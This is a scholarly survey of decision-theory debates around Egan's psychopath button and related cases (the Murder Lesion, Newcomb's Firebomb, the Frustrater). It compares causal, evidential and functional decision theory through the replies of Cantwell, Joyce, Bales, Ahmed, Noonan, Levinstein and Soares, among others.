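Plommer still tentatively sides with Joyce, but points out a remaining problem. If Paul picks pressing and sees his hand move towards the button, his credence that he will press goes up, which is enough to make him prefer to refrain. To press, he must either somehow keep his resting credences until it is too late to stop, or carry on with an act he now thinks is worse. Cantwell set out to solve this problem about intentions, and updating by imaging would be one way to keep the old credences.

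However, it would be awkward to add imaging to Joyce's account. If Paul images on his inclination to press, as Cantwell wants him to image on the decision, he never moves towards indifference, and CDT recommends only pressing. A defender who wants Joyce's conclusion has to let Paul learn about himself from his inclinations, but also explain why he should stop learning when an inclination becomes a decision.

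Cantwell and Joyce both think it can be rational to perform an unratifiable act. Cantwell grants that CDT can recommend such an act over its alternative, whereas Joyce holds that in Egan's cases CDT at most permits one.

### The Blade Runner's Button

In *Intentions and instability*, Bales (2018) wants a stronger result, in which the agent actually refrains. He replaces the psychopaths with androids to avoid a story about exterminating people with a mental health condition. Lil has a button that would permanently deactivate every android. She mildly wants this to happen, and she strongly wants to live. She thinks she is probably not an android, but she knows that humans tend not to press such buttons and that androids have hidden self-destructive tendencies.

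Deactivating the androids is worth 5 and dying is worth −100, so pressing yields −95 if Lil is an android and 5 if she is human. Her credence that she is an android starts at 0.01, which gives U(press) = 0.01 × (−95) + 0.99 × 5 = 4, compared with 0 for refraining.

Like Cantwell, Bales applies decision theory to decisions, understood as the forming of intentions. He draws on Brian Hedden's argument that an agent can be wrong about which acts she is able to perform. A theory meant to guide her should therefore assess decisions, which she can be sure she is able to make. Bales takes his account of intentions from Michael Bratman and Richard Holton. On this account, an agent acts on an intention by default, unless she reconsiders and revises it. Whether she reconsiders is mostly a matter of habit, and habits can be more or less rational.

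Bales's rule for such habits compares what is at stake at two times. When the agent forms an intention, the initial stakes are how bad she thinks it would be to abandon it later. When she might reconsider, the later stakes are how bad she thinks it would be to keep it. She should reconsider if the later stakes are substantially greater and hold firm if they are substantially smaller. If they are similar, she may do either. For example, a man who resolves while sober not to drive after drinking should not reconsider when drunk, since keeping his resolution would be only a minor inconvenience. A woman who resolves not to dance when drunk may reconsider, because she thought dancing would only embarrass her.

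Lil first forms the intention to press when only the survival of the androids is at stake. She then becomes 99 per cent confident that she is an android, and now her life is at stake, so she reconsiders. Keeping the intention scores 0.99 × (−95) + 0.01 × 5 = −94 and revising it scores 0, so she switches to refraining. Paul would now have been tempted to switch back to pressing, but Lil isn't. She formed her new intention to save her life, and the only reason to reopen it is the much smaller benefit of getting rid of the androids, so she keeps it and does not press.

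The result depends on the habit, because if Lil did reconsider, she would by then think herself human again, and CDT would again recommend pressing. Bales replies that CDT assesses decisions, not habits of reconsidering. He accepts that his defence would not protect a broader version of the theory that also assessed habits. The rule also gives a less clear answer when the payoffs are closer together. In Joyce's Murder Lesion, the worst outcome is only three times as bad as the best is good, and it is hard to say whether the later stakes are then "substantially" greater.

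Bales considers the objection that Lil should not reconsider because she foresaw the change when she formed her intention, and so had already taken it into account. He answers with an example adapted from David Gauthier. A small boy who finds girls unappealing learns that he will feel differently in a few years, and resolves never to date them. When the time comes, he plainly should reconsider, although he foresaw the change, because he now believes he would be giving up something far more important. Bales concludes that what is at stake matters more than whether the change was foreseen.

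The boy is an imperfect parallel, because his desires have changed and Lil's have not. A more direct answer is that the objection wrongly assumes Lil has already counted the change of belief. U(press) = 4 does not include it, just as U does not include what Paul would learn about himself.

Another of Bales's replies faces a harder problem. Someone might object that forming an intention only to drop it wastes effort. Bales responds that if Lil knows she would drop the intention to press, forming it leads to refraining instead of pressing, minus the bother of changing her mind, which he puts at −1. Under CDT, she should then intend to refrain from the outset. But Lil's evidence was that *pressing* is a sign of being an android. If she expects to drop the intention, she doesn't expect to press, and it is no longer clear why forming the intention should convince her that she is an android. Without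 that conviction, she has no reason to drop it. The reply works only if androids are also much more likely than humans to form the intention, which is suggested but not stated in the story.

Bales and Cantwell therefore start from a similar view of decisions but reach opposite conclusions about whether to press. Cantwell changes how the agent updates, so that she can carry out the decision to press. Bales leaves her with the alarming new belief, so she decides not to press. His version will satisfy anyone who shares Egan's intuition, and Lil doesn't have to ignore what she has learned about herself. But critics have to accept that there was nothing wrong with her first intention, since forming it harms nobody.

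### Is it only risk aversion?

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that the intuition against pressing may come simply from wariness of a small chance of death, and not from instability. In Solomon's version, dying is worth −1,000 and surviving in a world without psychopaths is worth 100. If Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, U(press) is 45. Solomon then applies Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which counts the worst outcome in full and adds the possible improvement at a reduced weight. If a cautious Paul squares the probability of the better outcome, pressing is worth −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25, and he refrains.

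Solomon takes no side on whether such caution is rational. Causal decision theorists can build it into their theory if it is, or dismiss the intuition as a familiar mistake if it isn't. The result depends on the figures, though. With the payoffs used for Paul earlier, the same degree of caution gives −90 + 100 × 0.95² = 0.25, so he should still press. The explanation also doesn't rely on the link between pressing and being a psychopath. A version of Joyce's chance device could test this. If risk aversion fully explained the intuition, people should be just as reluctant to press when a random fault, unconnected with their character, would kill them 5 per cent of the time.

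### The reception of Cantwell's paper

These defences developed largely independently of Cantwell's reply. Joyce does not cite it, although he published in *Synthese* a year after the reply appeared there. Nor does Bales, although his argument is the closest to Cantwell's and both cite Bratman's 1987 book on intention. Armendt and Solomon do not cite it either, and it is not in the bibliography of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT.

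Later writers have mostly used Joyce's account to represent CDT in unstable cases. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents it as the extension of CDT to such cases, and argues that the rival functional decision theory gets the Murder Lesion right. In 2015, Plommer asked how an agent could carry out an unratifiable decision. He described the problem as unresolved and did not mention the answer Cantwell had proposed five years earlier.

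## The same cases in evidential and functional decision theory

EDT recommends that Paul not press the button, because V(press) is −85 and V(refrain) is 0. It also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because in both cases it evaluates each act by the credences the agent would have on learning that she had done it. Cantwell's charge of inconsistency does not affect EDT, which uses 0.95 only as Paul's credence conditional on pressing. EDT also avoids the problem about intentions that takes up the rest of Cantwell's reply. Once Paul has decided to refrain, V still ranks pressing last, provided that pressing would still give him new evidence about himself.

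Suppose instead that his inclination to refrain had already given him all the evidence his act could give about whether he is a psychopath. His credence that he is one would then be 0.0125 whether or not he pressed, so V(press) would equal U(press) at 8.75, and EDT would also recommend pressing. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey tried to use self-knowledge of this kind to bring EDT into line with CDT. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that a later attempt by Simon Huttegger, which uses Skyrms's model of deliberation, needs further assumptions, and that these are more questionable in Death in Damascus than in Newcomb's problem.

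### From Newcomb's problem to the button

Egan accepted CDT's verdict on Newcomb's problem and rejected its verdict on the button. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that nobody can consistently do both. If Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, he argues, Egan's cases don't either, so they add nothing to any existing argument against it.

Ahmed's argument adds a second button, B, to Egan's button, A. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it is not evidence of being one, and it costs a small fee. Schwarz discusses the version in Ahmed's 2014 book and gives these payoffs, to which we can add the values of U at Paul's initial credence of 0.05.

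| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | 10 | 5 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 | 4 |
| Press neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Paul can only press B or do nothing, everyone agrees that he should press B. If he has to press either A or B, he faces a Newcomb problem. A is better by 1 whether or not he is a psychopath, but choosing it is bad news, so EDT recommends paying the fee to press B. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should therefore prefer A to B. But if A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing, then A is better than doing nothing, and Paul should press A, which is Egan's button. Someone who two-boxes but refuses to press it has circular preferences. Ahmed's *Push the Button* (2012) concludes that this violation of transitivity is untenable and that CDT stands.

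Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A changes with the alternatives. When Paul has to choose between A and B, he can foresee that he will choose A, so he should become confident that he is a psychopath, and A is then worth about −90. When he can refrain, he should end up undecided, as on Joyce's account, and A is then worth 0. If all three options are available, he should still be 90 per cent inclined to do nothing and 10 per cent inclined to press A. B is then worth −1, so his preferences aren't circular. Schwarz also finds the forced choice odd. Since the psychopaths die either way, he doesn't see why unwillingness to pay a fee would be a sign of psychopathy. The story seems to require that psychopaths tend to follow CDT.

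Cantwell can't use this reply. If Paul updates by imaging on his own decisions, his credence stays at 0.05 in all three choices, and each step of Ahmed's argument holds. This isn't a problem for Cantwell, because he already accepts that CDT can recommend pressing. Ahmed in effect gives two-boxers a reason, missing from Cantwell's paper, to distrust the intuition against pressing.

### Newcomb's Firebomb

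Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, accepts Ahmed's conditional but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that pressing is irrational, so two-boxing must be too. He works mainly with another of Egan's cases, Newcomb's Firebomb, which he reaches in four steps. In this case, an opaque box definitely contains $1,000,000, along with a firebomb, and a second box contains $1,000. If the predictor expected the agent to take both boxes, she has rigged the second so that opening it will burn the million.

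1. The second box holds only $900, and there is no predictor. The agent's credence that the box contains a trigger is less than one in 200 million. Everyone should take both boxes, since the expected loss is about half a cent.
2. The agent must take the million together with either a $900 box or a $1,000 box. The predictor has rigged both boxes if she expected the agent to choose the $1,000. Choosing it yields $100 more whatever she did, so someone who two-boxes in Newcomb's problem should choose it.
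3. The agent may now also take the million alone. Noonan argues that this is still worse than adding the $900, as in step 1, and that the $900 is still worse than the $1,000, as in step 2.
4. Removing the $900 box leaves Newcomb's Firebomb. Taking away an inferior option can't make the $1,000 box a bad choice, so a two-boxer has to allow taking it.

Noonan thinks this result is absurd, because an agent who takes both boxes is almost certain to burn a million dollars to gain a thousand.

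A causal decision theorist can resist step 3. Suppose that utility is proportional to money, and let q be the agent's credence that the predictor has rigged the boxes. Adding the $900 box is then worth 1,000,900 − 1,000,000q, which is better than a guaranteed million only if q is below 0.0009. Noonan stipulates that q is tiny *given* that the agent chooses the $900, but CDT uses the unconditional credence, which rises as soon as she leans towards the $1,000. Noonan acknowledges in a footnote that an agent convinced she will take the $1,000 must think that taking the million alone would be better than adding the $900. He denies that she therefore loses the argument for adding the $900, but anyone who follows Joyce or Schwarz will say that she does.

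Noonan's explanation of why the Firebomb differs from Newcomb's problem also helps his opponents somewhat. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is guaranteed to get more by taking both boxes than she would by taking one, whatever the predictor did, and she knows this in advance. She has no such guarantee in the Firebomb or the button case. Noonan says this guarantee is the only reason anyone has for two-boxing. If so, a two-boxer who refuses to press the button can say that she two-boxes because of the guarantee and refrains from pressing because it is missing. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, deny that the guarantee is the only reason. They think the dominance principle behind it is false, and they defend two-boxing by a principle about guidance and actual value instead.

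Noonan tentatively adds that "getting more than I would have got otherwise" is the wrong sort of aim. He imagines a businessman who only wants to earn more than his rival would have, and who believes the rival would have made at most a million. This aim rules out a deal worth $900,000, but gives him no reason to prefer a deal worth three million to one worth two. Likewise, someone who has decided to two-box believes that one box would have yielded nothing, and the aim of getting more than nothing does not favour two boxes over one. Cantwell's 2012 theory bears on this argument because it derives two-boxing from "if I do" conditionals when the choice is open, so the agent can say that she *will* get less if she takes one box.

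### Can anyone take both boxes and refrain?

Keeping both verdicts requires blocking the argument from Newcomb's problem to the button, ideally with a theory that explains where the argument fails. One idea is to combine U and V. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that decision theory should allow for uncertainty about decision theory itself, and that this makes sense of our intuitions about both the Smoking Lesion and the button.

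In a simple version, an agent is 90 per cent confident in CDT and 10 per cent confident in EDT, and weights U and V accordingly. Pressing then scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−85) = −4, so Paul refrains. Smoking beats abstaining by 1 on U and loses by 5 on V, a net advantage of 0.4, so Susan smokes. These are the two verdicts Egan wanted. But in the Newcomb problem with a 95 per cent reliable predictor, taking both boxes gains 1,000 on U and loses 899,000 on V, so the agent takes only one. With these figures, no single weight gives both two-boxing and refraining, because two-boxing requires a weight on EDT of less than 1/900 and refraining requires more than 1/18.

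Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated* (2024), find a more general difficulty, though they discuss a different pair of verdicts, two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope in the Frustrater. In the Frustrater, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A predictor has put $100 in whichever box she expects the agent not to take, or $50 in each if she expects the agent to take the envelope. EDT recommends the envelope, because whichever box the agent takes will probably be empty. CDT recommends a box, because the boxes hold $100 between them, so at least one must have an expected value of $50 or more.

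They then double the money in the boxes and add a Newcomb problem. The agent can pay $20 for the envelope instead of taking it for free, and a second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if she expected the agent to pay. Someone who two-boxes in Newcomb's problem should refuse to pay, because paying doesn't affect whether the extra $40 is there. If they also avoid the boxes in the Frustrater, they should avoid them here too, and so take the envelope for free.

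| Option | V | U, compared with taking the envelope free |
|---|---|---|
| Take the envelope free | 40 | 0 |
| Pay $20 for the envelope | 60 | −20 |
| Take the better box | 0 | At least +60 |

No weighting of U and V selects the free envelope. If V gets more than half the weight, paying ranks highest, and otherwise a box does. Borchert and Spencer show that two recent theories designed to deliver both verdicts also fail here. Dmitri Gallow's theory recommends a box, and Spencer's own recommends paying.

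This makes it less likely that a compromise between U and V will explain why one should two-box and leave Egan's button alone. It does not refute someone who does both, since refraining from pressing at least maximises V. In his 2025 defence of CDT, Solomon questions whether the Frustrater needs a new theory, and treats taking the envelope as ordinary risk aversion. If an agent thinks each box equally likely to hold the $100 and squares the probability of the better outcome, a box is worth only 100 × 0.5² = 25, less than the envelope's 40.

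Daniel Dohrn's *Egan and Agents* starts from EDT and corrects it where he thinks it misleads. To test for this, he supposes first that a feature the act does not influence is present, and then that it is absent. He applies the test to Coco, a chocolate lover from an example by Huw Price. A pre-migrainous state causes both migraines and a craving for chocolate. If Coco is in that state, EDT makes abstaining look better than it is, and if he is not, EDT makes eating look worse than it is. Either way, he knows in advance that the comparison will mislead him. Paul does not know this about his own case, because if he is a psychopath, EDT correctly implies that pressing would kill him and refraining would not.

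When EDT fails the test, Dohrn replaces the credences conditional on each act with a single "fictive" credence, normally their average. Coco's credence that he is in the pre-migrainous state is 0.9 if he eats and 0.2 if he abstains, so he uses 0.55 for both. A migraine has a utility of −100 and chocolate a utility of 1. Under EDT, eating scores −89 and abstaining −20, but with the shared credence they score −54 and −55, so he eats. The same method recommends two-boxing, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 at any shared credence. For Paul, Dohrn assumes credences of 0.9 and 0.2 and utilities of −10 for being a psychopath, −100 for dying and 20 for surviving in a world without psychopaths. Averaging the credences gives −51.5 for pressing and −5.5 for refraining, so Paul refrains.

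The method secures both verdicts, but the average depends on how we count the options. Suppose, keeping the earlier figures, that Paul can refrain by walking into any of ten rooms, none of which reveals anything about his character. The average over the eleven options is (0.95 + 10 × 0.0125) / 11, or about 0.098. Pressing is then worth about 0.2 and becomes the best option, although nothing important has changed. Dohrn allows Paul to use a higher credence because an error could kill him. This would restore the verdict, but the verdict would then depend on caution about risk rather than on the average. Dohrn also rejects the obvious alternative, Paul's unconditional credence, partly because using it would favour pressing. Like Cantwell, Dohrn asks Paul to deliberate with a credence that his evidence does not support, and each chooses the one that leads to the verdict he favours.

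### Functional decision theory

According to functional decision theory (FDT), one should choose as if settling the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (journal version 2020), Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares explain FDT by comparing what agents who follow different decision theories suppose when they consider an option.

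A follower of CDT supposes that her act is different. She changes the act and whatever it causes, and leaves everything else alone, including any prediction already made. A follower of FDT supposes that her decision procedure gives a different output. She changes her act, but also any prediction that depends on the procedure, since a good predictor must in some way track what it would output. She then chooses the act with the highest value of

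U_FDT(A) = Σ P(s | do(procedure outputs A)) · u(A,s)

where the sum runs over states of the world s, and "do" means setting the output to A and adjusting only what depends on it. Levinstein and Soares summarise this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction changes with the output of the agent's decision procedure, so a follower of FDT takes one box. But suppose the predictor looks only at eye colour, because 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed follower of FDT would then take both, since her procedure has no influence on her eyes. EDT differs from FDT because it counts every correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). FDT recommends one-boxing because the predictor reasons about the agent's behaviour, and it recommends smoking because a carcinogenic lesion involves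 no such reasoning.

Levinstein and Soares also use a case of Ahmed's to argue that CDT overlooks something. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and you can pay $1 to choose between them with a coin whose outcome he cannot predict. If survival is worth $1,000, CDT always values one of the cities at $500 or more and the coin at $499, so it advises against buying the coin, although you are certain to die without it. FDT recommends buying it because, if you choose without it, Death will be in whichever city your decision procedure selects.

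Egan doesn't specify whether psychopathy depends on Paul's decision procedure, as a prediction of his choice would, or is independent of it, like eye colour. Levinstein and Soares prefer to think of a psychopath as someone who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances. What Paul would do depends on his decision procedure, so if it outputs "press", he is a psychopath and dies. He therefore refrains, without needing Joyce's adjustments of credence. With the payoffs used earlier, he refrains as long as supposing that his procedure outputs "press" raises the probability that he is a psychopath above 0.1.

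Levinstein and Soares mention another model in a note, on which psychopathy bypasses Paul's reasoning and partly controls his behaviour directly. If psychopaths and other people are still equally likely to act on their reasoning, FDT should use the initial credence of 0.05, and it then recommends pressing. Cantwell wrote before anyone had formulated FDT, but his demand that critics judge a theory by the description it evaluates applies especially strongly here. His focus on decisions also resembles FDT's focus on the output of deliberation, but he treats what Paul's decision reveals about Paul as a side-effect, whereas on Levinstein and Soares's preferred model the decision settles it.

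### The Murder Lesion as a test of FDT

Levinstein and Soares criticise CDT for allowing the agent to shoot in the Murder Lesion even when nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion. (They say that she will shoot 25 per cent of the time, but that is her resting credence in the lesion. With Joyce's figures, her resting credence in shooting is about 32 per cent.) But on an obvious way to apply FDT, if the lesion is a cause of the procedure's output, then changing the output doesn't change whether she has the lesion, so FDT also allows her to shoot. The 2017 version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* therefore introduces the case as an alleged counterexample to FDT, since FDT would be making the mistake it was meant to correct.

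They answer that this model is self-contradictory. FDT is a fixed mathematical function that returns the same output whenever it receives the same beliefs and goals, so a lesion can't change that output, only whether the person acts on it.

They offer one way to fill in the details. Some people have wiring that makes them shoot automatically with probability y, and the rest have wiring that makes them abstain automatically with probability y. Otherwise, they do what FDT recommends. People with the lesion have the shooting wiring with probability x, and people without it have the abstaining wiring with probability x. FDT's recommendation matters only in the remaining 1 − y of cases, and 20 per cent of those people have the lesion, just as in the whole population. Recommending "shoot" therefore adds

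(1 − y) × (0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10) = 2(1 − y),

which is positive, so FDT recommends shooting. People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who abstain, but Levinstein and Soares attribute this to factors that FDT does not control.

But the model does not fit Joyce's statistics. If FDT recommends shooting, the shooting rates of people with and without the lesion add up to 2 − y, which is at least 1, whereas Joyce's rates of 0.8 and 0.1 add up to 0.9. We can repair the model by setting each group's wiring separately. For example, FDT might control 5 per cent of each group, while 75 per cent of people with the lesion and 5 per cent of the others shoot automatically. Shooting is then worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

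But if the groups can differ, the share of each group that acts on FDT's recommendation can differ too. If people with the lesion are more than a third likelier than others to act on it, shooting has a negative expected value and FDT recommends abstaining. Joyce's statistics do not include these shares. Levinstein and Soares accept that different details can call for different answers. FDT therefore gives Egan's verdict about the button on their preferred model and the opposite of his verdict about the Murder Lesion on the model they work out, but neither result follows from the stories as Egan told them.

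### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek identifies two main challenges to FDT. Some of its verdicts are very counterintuitive, and it needs a theory of counterpossibles, which are conditionals that suppose something impossible. If a function in fact outputs "refrain" for a given input, it is mathematically impossible for it to output "press" for that input, yet FDT requires an agent to consider what would happen if it did.

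Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, argues against their account in *On Functional Decision Theory*. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes one of his arguments. Mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, anything follows from them. It would be true both that Paul dies if his procedure outputs "press" and that he lives for ever if it does.

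Levinstein and Soares concede that no full theory of such suppositions exists, but reply that their cases don't need one because it is clear enough that all copies of a function must change together. This is plausible for a predictor who runs a copy of the agent's procedure. It helps less with the button case, where it is hard to say whether psychopathy changes too.

Defenders of FDT also argue that CDT has the same problem. If the laws of nature and the distant past determine that Paul will refrain, he must still suppose that he presses in order to apply CDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* responds that CDT does not hold the initial conditions of the universe fixed, so Paul can suppose that they were different in whatever way his pressing would require. That supposition may be strange, but it describes a possible world, whereas there is no possible world in which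 a function returns a different answer from the one it actually returns.

Cantwell's 2012 theory would be stricter with both, because it gives a conditional no truth value in histories where its "if" clause is false and cannot come true. "If my procedure outputs 'press', I die" therefore has no truth value in any history unless the procedure does output "press". A follower of FDT who adopted Cantwell's conditionals could evaluate only the option her procedure was going to select.
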